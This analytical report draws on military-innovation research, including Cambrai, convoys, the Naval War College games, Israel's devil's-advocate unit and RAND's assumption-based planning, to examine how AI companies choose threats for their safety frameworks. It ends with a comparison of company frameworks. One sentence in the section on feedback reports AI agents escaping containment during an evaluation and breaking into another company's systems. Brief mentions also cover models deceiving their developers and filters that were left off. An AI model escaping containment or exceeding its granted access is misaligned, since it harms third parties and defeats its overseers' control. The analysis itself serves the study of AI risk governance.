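A measure of effectiveness is the quantity an organization watches to judge whether its work serves its final goal. In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen argues that a good one links the goal of the war, the operations meant to achieve it, and indicators of whether they are working. If the indicators have little to do with the goal, an army can improve for years at something that doesn't help it win. Rosen tells of an American officer who insisted that the United States was never defeated tactically in Vietnam, and a North Vietnamese officer who replied that this was true but irrelevant. A gun crew that sees it has missed its target will correct its aim, but the miss gives it no reason to ask whether the target matters.

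The British army had tanks from 1916 but was slow to recognize their value. Commanders were used to judging an attack by how far it moved the front line. At Cambrai in November 1917, several hundred tanks helped the British advance about as far in a day as they had in more than three months at Ypres. The Germans retook most of the ground within three weeks, so by the commanders' usual measure the tanks had achieved almost nothing.

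By then, however, the army increasingly understood the war as attrition, a contest over which side would run out of men first, so the useful measure of tanks was how many casualties they saved. Rosen argues that their value became clear only when planners compared the manpower that different kinds of attack used up. Cambrai looked very good on that comparison. Even then the army learned slowly, because it had poor figures for German casualties, which it needed to measure attrition, and no central body was responsible for working out how tanks should fight.

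American submarines in the Pacific show that a force can adapt quickly without understanding the effect it is having. Before the war, their captains trained to support the battle fleet and to stay hidden. After Pearl Harbor their main targets became merchant ships, and many captains were too cautious. The Navy replaced them with younger officers, who attacked more aggressively and used decoded Japanese messages to find convoys. Sinkings rose, but Rosen finds that the Navy understood only very late how the submarine campaign was affecting Japan's war economy. In a count of ships sunk, a tanker bringing oil to Japan counts the same as an empty freighter leaving it. If someone had been tracking Japan's imports, the Navy might have concentrated on tankers sooner.

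Measuring the right quantity does not help much if the data are bad. The Americans who picked bombing targets in Germany tried to measure the effect on the German economy. They targeted ball-bearing factories and were slow to recognize the importance of oil, because they knew too little about how German industry used bearings and oil.

Scott Gartner's *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997) is about when organizations notice that a strategy is failing. According to a synopsis from the bookseller Blackwell's, Gartner argues that they judge performance by "dominant" indicators, which are numbers, and that different parts of a government watch different ones. They reconsider when their main indicator shifts sharply, but may not when it is bad but steady. One case is Britain's adoption of convoys in the First World War. In early 1917 German submarines began sinking merchant ships without warning,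 and monthly losses rose from under 400,000 tons in January to over 800,000 in April. The Admiralty, which had long resisted convoys, then began to organize them.

The Admiralty had resisted convoys partly because it relied on a misleading count of ships. Its weekly figures showed about 2,500 ships entering British ports and as many leaving, most of them small coastal vessels. That was far more than it could escort, and it made the losses look small. Fewer than 150 ocean-going ships arrived each week, and Britain depended on them for food. If submarines sank 30 ocean-going ships in a week, the loss would be 0.6 percent of all 5,000 voyages but about 10 percent of the roughly 300 ocean-going ones. If Gartner is right, an organization that relies on an indicator like that will not become alarmed until the damage is large enough to show up even in a poor indicator.

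After the Tet offensive of 1968, American commanders in Vietnam could point to very heavy enemy losses as proof of success, while many officials in Washington paid more attention to the number of Americans dying. When two parts of a government disagree about whether a campaign is working, at least one may be using the wrong measure, a possibility worth investigating before the next battle.

All this is easier in wartime, when a service can count sinkings and casualties. In peacetime it can only write down which results it expects to matter and why, so that others can look for gaps. The nuclear planners who counted blast damage but left out fire damage could have found that omission this way.

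### War games and fleet exercises

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College moved model ships across a floor marked as an ocean while umpires calculated the damage from tables. From 1923 to 1940 the Navy also held 21 large exercises at sea, called fleet problems. The games cost little enough that officers could repeat them many times with different choices. The exercises tested whether real ships and crews could do what the players had assumed.

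Besides showing how carriers might fight, the games helped the Navy see that it was preparing for too short a war with Japan. The early plan was to cross the Pacific quickly, relieve the Philippines and win one great battle. In game after game, the American fleet arrived damaged, short of fuel and far from any dockyard. By the mid-1930s, the Navy planned a slower advance, capturing islands for bases along the way.

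Games can teach this kind of lesson well because distances and fuel consumption are known in advance. They are much less reliable for predicting what an enemy will do or what secret weapons it has. The Navy badly underestimated Japan's long-range torpedoes and its skill at fighting at night. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, was therefore too generous when he later said that the college had played the war in so many ways that nothing surprised the Navy except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships.

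The college also limited what it could learn from its games by playing mostly against Japan and sometimes against Britain. In 1942 German submarines sank hundreds of merchant ships in American waters, many of them close to shore, and the Navy was not ready to protect them. An organization that always plays the same war will get better at fighting it without discovering that a different one is coming.

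Exercises can also teach a false lesson. Peacetime practice had persuaded many American submariners that aircraft and sonar would find them easily, so captains learned to attack from deep water by listening for their targets. This proved far too cautious in the war. Exercise rules determine which behavior succeeds, and the people who write them usually share the service's assumptions, as the RAF's officers did when they played both attackers and defenders.

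Sometimes commanders reject the result of a war game that later proves accurate. In 1938 the French general André-Gaston Prételat ran a map exercise in which German forces came through the Ardennes and reached the river Meuse in 60 hours. The high command thought him too pessimistic and did not change its plan. In 1940 the Germans reached the Meuse in about 57 hours. American carriers made surprise attacks on Pearl Harbor in exercises in 1932 and 1938, yet *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), by the RAND researcher Dewar, describes American officers who in 1940 dismissed the idea of a Japanese air attack on Hawaii without considering it.

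### Appointing someone to disagree

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had seen their armies gathering but believed Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. After the war, the intelligence directorate created a small devil's-advocate unit to challenge the directorate's assessments. The unit is also called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

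Analysts who contradict senior officers may damage their careers, but the head of this unit has the job of contradicting them. The unit can also reach people whom an ordinary analyst can't. Its official task, at least, made it the kind of safeguard that should have prevented another failure like the one in 1973.

Fifty years and one day after that attack, Hamas fighters from Gaza broke through the border and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's head warned four times in the preceding three weeks that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings went in writing to all senior decision-makers in the army and the government. This account comes from the broadcaster Channel 12, not an official inquiry, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the unit did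 what it was created to do, but its warnings made very little difference.

People without that official role were no more persuasive. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Israel's signals intelligence unit wrote to senior intelligence officers that Hamas's plan was no longer "only on paper", according to IDA, an American defense research institute. A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." The appointed dissenter reached more powerful readers than the sergeant did.

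One explanation is that readers discount warnings from someone whose job is to give them, and they have some reason to. If the unit warned of war in most months, another warning in September 2023 gave its readers little new information. Outsiders can't check how often the unit had been wrong, because most of its work is secret. A unit like this needs a record of its correct warnings and false alarms so that it can earn trust and others can judge whether it deserves it.

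The warning may also have been too general. A "confrontation" with Hamas could have meant rocket fire, for which Israel was well prepared. Defending against an invasion would have required more troops at the border, and the best reason to send them was a Hamas attack plan that Israeli intelligence had obtained more than a year earlier and called Jericho Wall. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that, according to a classified internal inquiry, nobody ever briefed the head of the army's Operations Division on the plan. Israel considered Hamas a threat but expected the wrong kind of attack from it. Yehoshua's *October 7 was not an accident—it was a disease* reports that the commander of the signals intelligence unit later said, "we did not see Hamas as an army".

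Leaders can also dismiss a clear warning because it conflicts with their policy. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, cites research by Douglas Borer and others that found American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defense officials largely failed to recognize it because they were pursuing other policies. Something similar may have happened in Israel. *‘This was communicated at every level’* (Karni and Liebermann, 2026) reports a former aide's claim that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu received internal warnings of possible war.

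The evidence on assigned dissent is therefore discouraging, but most of it comes from one disaster, and nobody holds an inquiry when a warning prevents one. The main weakness seems to be that nobody has to do anything about a dissenting memo. A stronger rule would require the memo's readers to say what evidence would change their minds.

### Assumption-based planning

Planners can also write that evidence down before anyone disagrees. RAND developed a method for this in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while helping the US Army think about wars up to thirty years away. The 1993 report *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues), which shares its title with Dewar's later book, describes five steps.

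- Planners list the assumptions that a plan depends on. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
- They mark those that a plausible event could overturn within the planning period.
- For each of these they name signposts, which are events or thresholds that would clearly show that the assumption is becoming weaker.
- They choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, or less likely if its failure would be welcome.
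- They choose hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails anyway.

The French plan of 1940, for example, sent the best mobile divisions into Belgium and assumed, among other things, that German armor would need more than a week to get through the Ardennes and across the Meuse. The whole plan was in trouble if that assumption was wrong, and Prételat's exercise had shown that it could be. A signpost might have been the arrival of four or more of Germany's ten armored divisions opposite Luxembourg. Blocking the forest roads and strengthening the defenses at Sedan would have been shaping actions, and keeping the main reserve behind the center of the line would have been a hedge.

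The RAND method also includes a test of timing. If a signpost will give enough warning to carry out an action, the action can wait. If it won't, and the organization could not act quickly enough after the assumption fails, the organization should consider acting now. German forces needed about 60 hours to reach the Meuse, and the French could not have brought their reserve back from the Dutch border in that time, so the hedge had to be in place before the attack began.

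The example is easy because we now know which assumption failed. Planners in 1939 would have had a long list of assumptions to watch, and the Germans could have moved tanks opposite Luxembourg as a bluff. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and hard to fake, and they found it difficult to identify such signposts in practice. They identified 23 assumptions in the Army's ideas about future war, 8 of which nobody had written down. One of the 8 was that American long-range weapons would work. Signposts for it were fairly easy to name, such as an enemy demonstrating a defense against precision weapons. Another assumption was that the Army would keep a leading role in maintaining stability around the world. Workshop participants could not think of any single event that would clearly show this assumption was failing.

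To find out what might change, the RAND team asked 16 researchers and Army officers to imagine they had been asleep for thirty years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army was now for. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter, without requiring them to predict any. This is a clever way to stop people from extending current trends, but all 16 worked at RAND, so they may have overlooked some of the same things.

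There is little evidence on whether the method works, and most of it comes from the method's inventors. Dewar reports that identifying the assumption about long-range weapons led the Army to address it explicitly in its doctrine, but American superiority in those weapons then grew, so events never tested the change. In late 2000 a manufacturing company learned that it had assumed continued economic growth in its plans, but the market fell before the company had fully considered what to do. Dewar and colleagues admit that no one can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. That is a low standard, since planners may find a method useful because it reassures them.

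In 2001 the American strategist Echevarria, an independent critic, listed faulty assumptions behind Rapid Decisive Operations, a fashionable concept for winning wars quickly, and suggested adapting the RAND method to examine such concepts. One assumption was that a country could combine all its forms of power in a single fast operation, although blockades and sanctions generally take a long time. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought in Iraq for more than eight years. Echevarria had questioned the expectation of a quick and final result while there was still time to reconsider it, though his list was not a prediction of that war.

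### Signposts that people explain away

Israel had something close to a set of signposts in 2023. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes an "indicators and warnings model", a collection of unusual activities that together would suggest an attack. One officer consulted it as soon as he heard that Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, which would let their phones work on Israeli networks.

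Forty-five SIM cards were activated between the evening of October 5, 2023, and two hours before Hamas's attack on October 7. Israel's domestic security agency dismissed the signal because a similar number had been activated a year earlier and nothing had followed, according to the agency's published findings (Michigan Public, 2025). The military's inquiry found that intelligence officers had reasoned in the same way. *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* (Ynetnews) reports that the officers found a plausible explanation for each sign, including suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket units, and that the explanation was mainly that it had happened before. Another sign, which Israel cleared for publication only in 2026, was that Hamas's military chief had entered an emergency shelter, according to *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026).

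Officers who judge each sign separately can be reasonable about each one and still miss what the signs mean together. Suppose the chance of an invasion on a given night is 1 in 1,000, and each sign is three times as likely before an invasion as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance to about 0.3 percent, which few commanders would act on. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 243 and raise the chance to about 20 percent. The real signs were not independent, because a Hamas training exercise could have produced several at once, so the true figure would have been lower. But even a 5 percent chance would justify waking the border garrisons.

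That night there were options between ignoring the signs and mobilizing for war. At 4:30 in the morning the head of the security agency discussed the signs with his deputies, and a team went south to prepare for a possible infiltration, but it was much too small. The signposts would have been more useful if the army had decided beforehand what to do when two or three of them appeared, starting with steps small enough to repeat after false alarms. Without such a plan, tired officers had to decide in the middle of the night how seriously to take a doubtful signal.

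### When the change is the mistake

An armed force can also weaken itself by changing, as the political scientist Kendrick Kuo describes in *Military Magic*. When a state takes on more commitments while its military resources shrink, senior officers are tempted to gamble on a radically new capability that seems able to meet all the commitments at once. They fund it by cutting older capabilities. In war, the new capability proves too specialized for the missions, the loss of the old ones leaves the force exposed, and combat units have to relearn what the service had abandoned.

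Kuo tests this on three historical comparisons.

| Comparison | Period of change | How Kuo judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| German and British armored warfare | 1919–39 | The Desert War in North Africa, 1940–42 |
| US Navy and US Air Force strategic air warfare | 1945–50 | The Korean War, 1950–53 |
| The US Army's pentomic and ROAD divisions | 1952–65 | No major war tested the pentomic division |

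The British army had an empire to police and a possible war in Europe to prepare for, and little money for either. It sidelined the officers who wanted to build the whole army around tanks, but its armored divisions still had many tanks and too little infantry and artillery. In the desert, British tanks repeatedly attacked without enough support and ran into German anti-tank guns. German armored divisions combined tanks, infantry and guns more closely. The British had to relearn methods of cooperation their army had known in 1918.

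After 1945 the United States took on new commitments in Europe and Asia while cutting its forces. The Air Force put long-range atomic bombing first, and in 1948 it reduced the command responsible for supporting ground troops to little more than a planning headquarters. When the Korean War began, the troops needed that support. The Navy had also wanted an atomic role but had less success, and its carriers and Marine squadrons were better prepared to help.

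In the 1950s, the New Look defense policy favored bombers, and the Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers to under 900,000. Its leaders redesigned the infantry division for atomic war. The new pentomic division had five battle groups, each smaller than a regiment. They would spread out so that one bomb could not destroy them all, then come together to attack. The design also gave the Army, whose budget was shrinking, a part in the atomic mission. But the division was hard for one commander to control, and many officers doubted that its thin battle groups could sustain a long conventional fight. Starting in 1961, the Army replaced it with the ROAD division, which could combine battalions in different ways for different wars.

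The pentomic case is the weakest of the three as evidence of harm in combat, because the division never fought a major war. It does show that an army can reorganize around a mistaken idea and abandon the result within about five years. Rosen, who found no clear case of a mistaken American innovation, would have to explain why this isn't one. Kuo's three comparisons are too few to show how often strained services gamble successfully. The Marine Corps had little money when it turned to island landings in 1933, and that worked well. Perhaps the difference is that its occupation duties were ending, so it had fewer commitments and did not have to pretend that one new capability would cover them all.

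Andrews and Macdonald (2016) describe the same trade-off in *Five Costs of Military Innovation*, but they do not test it against history as Kuo does. They argue that when money is short, investing in one mission weakens others, and they expected American skills in fighting insurgents to fade as the Pentagon moved money to new technology.

A simple budget shows why the gamble is attractive. Suppose a service has five missions that cost 25 units each by existing methods, but its budget is only 80. It can do three properly and must admit that it can't do the other two. Then someone proposes a new capability that costs 50 and is supposed to cover three missions. The remaining 30 pays for a fourth, so the service appears able to do four missions instead of three. If the new capability works for only one mission, the service can do only two, and it may not discover this until it has to fight.

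When a force is becoming dependent on a single guess about the next war, the signs are visible years ahead, unlike an enemy's intentions. Treaties and war plans show whether commitments are growing, and budgets show whether resources are keeping up. An outsider can also see whether a new capability is supplementing the old ones or replacing them, and whether the old ones are being cut before anyone has tested the replacement. These signs do not identify which war will come.

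Leaders in that position should be especially careful about promises about new technologies. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes American examples, including a naval rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity. Officials called it revolutionary, but the Navy canceled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years. The article attributes such optimism partly to competition between services and to program managers who overstate their case to get money. Both pressures are likely stronger when budgets are falling. The article recommends independent reviews and investment in stages.

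Rosen similarly advises armed forces to develop several options for new technology as far as prototypes, delay large purchases until they know more, and keep the ability to expand production quickly. The Navy could afford to lose the $500 million it spent on the rail gun because it had not scrapped its other guns to fund the project.

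## Whether the comparison with armed forces holds for AI companies

An AI company sells a product, competes with other firms and can't order its staff to stay, so an explanation of how the US Navy chooses which threats to prepare for may not apply to it. This report applies military research to AI companies by analogy. Armed forces choose as they do because of the conditions they work under, and AI companies may choose in the same way if they share those conditions. Four of these conditions matter most.

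- The real test of the organization's preparations is rare.
- Careers and budgets depend on the mission it has already chosen.
- Outsiders with authority over it don't know enough to judge its work.
- The threat comes from outside the organization.

No published study seems to apply military innovation research to AI safety. The closest, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), uses research on accidents instead. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" to describe how people come to accept a practice that breaks safety rules because nothing bad happens. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had documented erosion of the seals in its booster rockets, and each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies could drift in the same way while following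 all their own safety procedures.

Other writers borrow from studies of high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control centers, which do dangerous work with very few disasters. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) turns these organizations' habits into rules for documenting and testing research. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that a company can't simply adopt a safety culture because it grows out of how people work together.

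Accident research mostly explains how an organization neglects a danger it already knows about, as NASA did with the space shuttle's seals. Military innovation research deals more with how an organization chooses which dangers to prepare for. Applying it to AI companies is still an inference that nobody appears to have tested.

### Which parts of the theories can move

Griffin warns that scholars of military innovation often take ideas from other fields without learning what they meant there, which he calls "borrowing rather than sharing". One of his examples comes from management research. In single-loop learning, people correct errors but keep the same goals, while in double-loop learning they also question the goals. Military writers sometimes present single-loop learning as bad and double-loop learning as good, although in the original theory an organization needs both.

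Rosen's theory could be weakened in the same way. It describes military services that recruit people young, promote them from within and never hire senior officers from competitors. Without those details, the theory is reduced to the claim that careers influence what people work on, which is true of almost any workplace and explains very little.

In *An Army Transformed* (2010), Nielsen, an American army officer and political scientist, distinguishes two kinds of obstacles to change, which is useful for sorting the theories. Some exist in any large organization, such as standard procedures and leaders' interest in keeping things as they are, and these should apply to a large AI company too. Others come from being part of a government. Nielsen cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that legislatures and other outsiders largely control a government agency's money and goals,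 while business executives have much more freedom. The head of an AI company could reassign fifty people to work on a new threat next month, which few admirals could do.

The remaining obstacles to the comparison come from military work itself. The main one is that an armed force in peacetime only prepares for its main task, while an AI company performs its main task, building and selling AI systems, every day. The company's safety team is therefore more like a specialized branch within a service, such as the RAF officers who worked on air defense under chiefs who preferred bombers. In this comparison, the company's executives resemble both the chiefs and the ministers, since they control both promotions and the budget.

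### Daily feedback on the wrong harms

AI companies learn about common harms quickly. If a chatbot starts giving bad medical advice, users complain and staff can soon see whether a correction has worked. Ordinary use provides almost no such evidence about catastrophic harms, so for those the comparison with a peacetime army holds. The company may even be in a worse position, because the army at least knows it is untested. According to Barkett and colleagues, AI companies treat a release that causes no disaster as proof that both the model and its safety tests were sound.

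Uneventful releases are weak evidence that a company's models are safe. If each release had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 90 percent chance that ten releases in a row caused none. A company would need about 300 uneventful releases to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 in 100, and that assumes every model carries the same risk. If new models are more capable than old ones, the record of the old models is weaker evidence about the new ones.

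Near misses are more informative for AI companies than for armed forces, because an AI evaluation can turn into a real attack, while an army's exercise almost never does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Careers that can continue elsewhere

Nielsen quotes the political scientists Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow, who wrote that military promotion depends on years of "devotion to a service's mission". An officer who has spent twenty years with tanks has a strong incentive to believe the next war will need them. A researcher who has spent five years on biological misuse has a similar incentive to think it important, but can leave if the company loses interest.

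Many people leave AI companies for rivals. An analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, reported by Fortune (2025), found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, in the summer of 2026 and was reported within days to be rejoining OpenAI. But the SignalFire figures cover engineers in general, and pay may explain more of the movement than disagreements about threats. Strict noncompete agreements also stop some people from joining a rival.

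An AI researcher who studies a threat that is out of favor at their company can easily leave to work on it at a rival or a non-profit. This could keep the field as a whole working on the threat, but the company loses the person most likely to argue for preparing for it. American naval aviators had no other navy to join, so they stayed, and one of them eventually led the service. An AI company may therefore have less internal disagreement than a navy, even if AI companies disagree more with one another.

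Safety researchers outside the companies have no common command or promotion board, so Rosen's theory would apply to them only if something else, such as a few large funders, decided whose careers advanced.

### Outsiders with less knowledge and less power

AI regulators are probably even less able than defense ministers to judge the work they oversee. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate the most advanced systems by building them, so the expertise accumulates inside the companies and regulators fall further behind every year. The companies also often rely on private tests (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026), so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

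Some knowledge does get out of AI companies. University researchers can experiment on a public chatbot, whereas they could never get a bomber to test. Staff who resign take what they know with them, and a few have published warnings as they left. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's safeguards research did so in February 2026.

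A bigger difference is that governments have less power over AI companies than over their own armed forces. British ministers could order more fighter squadrons and pay for them. A regulator can require a company to publish a safety framework, but it doesn't normally fund the safety team or choose its leader. Posen's theory depends on politicians being able to force a change, and AI regulators may lack that power.

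### Threats that the company builds

The comparison is weakest on where the threat comes from. France prepared for an attack by an army that Germany had built, whereas AI companies build and sell the systems they are trying to guard against.

An army that finds a new enemy can ask for more money, while an AI company that finds a new danger may have to admit a fault in its product. The company therefore has a reason to play down threats, or to prefer those it already has a remedy for. But Barkett and colleagues note that for some companies, talking about safety is part of their commercial identity, and a warning about a model's dangerous abilities may also impress customers.

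An AI company can also remove some threats by not building or releasing a model. Research on armed forces offers little help in predicting when a company would do this, because armed forces can't remove an enemy by cancelling a project of their own. The case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, is a closer parallel. Boeing employees acting as representatives of the American aviation regulator did much of the safety analysis on their own company's aircraft. AI companies similarly write and run most of the tests that are supposed to restrain them.

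AI threats differ in how much they originate inside the company. A thief trying to steal a model is an outside opponent who can adapt to the company's defenses, much as an enemy army would. A model that deceives its developers is a result of their own training methods. Military research should therefore be more useful for understanding theft than deception.

### Change in months

Amphibious warfare took 35 years to establish, carrier aviation 25 and the army's use of helicopters 21, according to Nielsen's dates for Rosen's American cases. AI methods can change within months, and an AI company that wants specialists in a new threat can hire them instead of waiting for junior staff to be promoted. If Rosen's explanation applies to AI companies at all, hiring probably matters more than promotion.

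Ukraine's armed forces also changed quickly, which Zhuiko in Small Wars Journal attributes partly to constant feedback from the battlefield. AI companies can change quickly too, but they lack such feedback on catastrophic harms, so they could replace their threat model several times without getting closer to the right one.

### Five predictions that could fail

Despite these differences, each military explanation implies something about how AI companies' threat models should change, and each could turn out to be wrong.

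| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pressure | Companies add or strengthen a threat soon after a law or public incident that concerns it. | Most changes come before any such event, or major laws and incidents change nothing. |
| Careers | A threat gains weight after its specialists have joined a company and reached senior posts. | Companies commit to a threat first and hire afterwards, or drop it while its specialists are in charge. |
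| Culture | Companies facing the same demand respond differently, in line with beliefs their staff already held. | They respond alike, or their differences follow size and products instead of beliefs. |
| Frames | Risks with established tests take staff and money away from equally serious risks without them. | Companies put substantial resources into risks they can't yet measure. |
| Rivalry or copying | Companies' threat lists become more alike over time. | The lists stay different or drift apart. |

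A public incident is a poor test of outside pressure because it also gives a company new information. A law is a better test, as long as the researcher measures from when the company could first have anticipated it. Barkett and colleagues propose a related test using successive versions of safety policies. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information. If standards are slipping, revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the wording should become more permissive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections on manipulation and misalignment in 2025, so researchers already have revisions whose timing they can compare with these events.

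Job moves between AI companies can test whether specialists' careers influence which threats an organization prepares for, and armed forces can't offer this test. If careers matter, then when a group of specialists changes companies, the new company should give more weight to the threat they work on, and the old company should give it less. But specialists may choose a company because it already takes that threat seriously, so only commitments made after they arrive should count as evidence.

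Testing whether culture explains a company's choice of threats requires records of what staff believed before the decision. Without them, the test will repeat the circular reasoning that was a problem for cultural explanations of the French army. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped cyber attacks as a category in its framework in February 2026, although it still evaluates models for them, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had cyber thresholds. This difference could equally reflect different beliefs or different technical judgments. Companies may also differ because they face unequal pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that those with less capable models may face less demand for a thorough framework.

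Frames are hard to test from published lists, because companies can easily add a threat to a list. Staffing and budgets would be better evidence. The researcher also has to define in advance what counts as a well-measured risk. The main companies track biological misuse, although Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical limit based on its expected harm. The theory could still explain this, because companies can measure how well a model answers biology questions. A frame could form around that test even if nobody knows how much harm a high score implies, much as nuclear planners relied on the blast damage they could calculate.

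Companies' threat lists can also converge because the companies face the same laws or read the same research. Copying should leave more distinctive traces, such as borrowed wording or an odd omission that several companies share. The main companies all track cyber attacks, biological misuse and the automation of AI research, but their thresholds differ more than these categories do. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns how much extra harm to expect, so a model could cross one of OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anyone testing for convergence should therefore decide beforehand whether to compare categories or thresholds.

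Few cases are available for any of these tests. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models, that covered only twelve published safety policies. Those twelve are not independent, because companies can read one another's policies. If outsiders could reconstruct the order of events inside one company, that would probably be better evidence than a comparison of all twelve.

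## How AI companies choose the threats in their safety frameworks

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023 and explained most of the changes, which probably makes it the best-documented example of an AI company deciding which threats to prepare for. But Anthropic wrote the explanations itself, so they are better evidence of the reasons it was willing to give than of what persuaded its executives.

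### One threat from start to finish

In its safety framework, an AI company usually names a risk domain, such as biological weapons, and describes a threat model within it. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which an AI model would make that threat significantly worse. It then tests its models against the threshold and commits to a response if one of them reaches it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a threat model for biological weapons in which a person or small group with modest resources wants to kill many people and uses a chatbot to obtain a known pathogen. Anthropic prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It worries less about chemical weapons because an attacker would probably need many separate attacks to do comparable harm, and someone might notice the early ones.

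Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a threshold for help to non-experts, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A separate threshold for new kinds of weapon concerns well-funded teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

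Nobody can safely test whether a chatbot helps people build a biological weapon, so Anthropic tests closely related tasks. In its most realistic trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. A control group could use the internet, while others had a version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25 percent, participants using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and those using Claude Opus 4, a stronger model from May 2025, scored 63 percent.

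Anthropic had decided that a score 2.8 times the control group's would call for stronger safeguards. The Opus 4 group scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group, but its score was uncertain by 13 points either way. Even if the control group's score was exactly right, the true ratio could have been anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0. However, every participant made critical mistakes. Anthropic decided it could not rule out the danger and applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

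This cautious decision rested more on judgment than on the test. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It relies on cheaper automated tests to show that a new model is at least as capable as Opus 4, then applies the same safeguards. On one set of virology questions, Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent and human experts 22 percent. Anthropic admits that it is hard to tell from such scores how much a real attacker would gain over months of work. Experts disagree, for instance, about how far written advice can replace laboratory experience.

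The response includes classifiers, which are separate AI programs that read conversations and block dangerous answers. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around them, vets customers who need an exemption, and protects its models against theft. A published response may still fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that ended in April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its next risk report.

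### What the criteria leave out

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes four features of the risks that suit a safety framework.

- An AI model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already allow.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, affecting many people or costing tens of billions of dollars.
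- There is a credible route to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could happen instantly or be irreversible.

OpenAI applies a stricter version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The forum's list does not include measurability.

Anthropic's criteria are less strict. It looks for threats that are both highly likely and highly damaging, asks whether AI plays a clear part, and checks the answer against history. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and gives extra weight to threats that arrive with little warning.

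All these criteria favor sudden disasters over slow or scattered harms. Suppose bad medical advice from chatbots killed two in every million users each year. With a billion users, that would be 2,000 deaths a year. The British government classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people. But these deaths would be spread across the world and look like ordinary illness, so a company could easily conclude that they don't belong in its framework. Structural harms fit the criteria even less well. If AI gradually concentrated wealth and political power in a few companies, nobody could point to one model that crossed a threshold.

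The companies can reasonably argue that slow harms leave time to notice and correct them. Anthropic also says that concentrating on a few threats produces better safeguards than spreading its staff across many. It deals with other harms through its usage rules and its research on jobs and society. But even if a team is working on a threat outside the framework, that threat doesn't automatically get the regular published assessments and board attention that threats in the framework get.

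Slow harms can also be irreversible, and those that are would meet the forum's last criterion. Few companies have included slow harms on that basis. Anthropic comes closest, as it says it worries about automated research partly because such research could disrupt the balance of power within and between countries.

The forum also notes that governments generally acknowledge the risks in these frameworks, whereas views of other AI risks may vary between cultures. Broad agreement makes it easier for companies to cooperate. It also favors threats that nobody will dispute, much as rival armed services focus on the same threat when legislators already want to fund defenses against it.

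### Three lists compared

The table lists the domains in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as recorded in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). "Research only" means that OpenAI studies the threat but has not set a threshold for it.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
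|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
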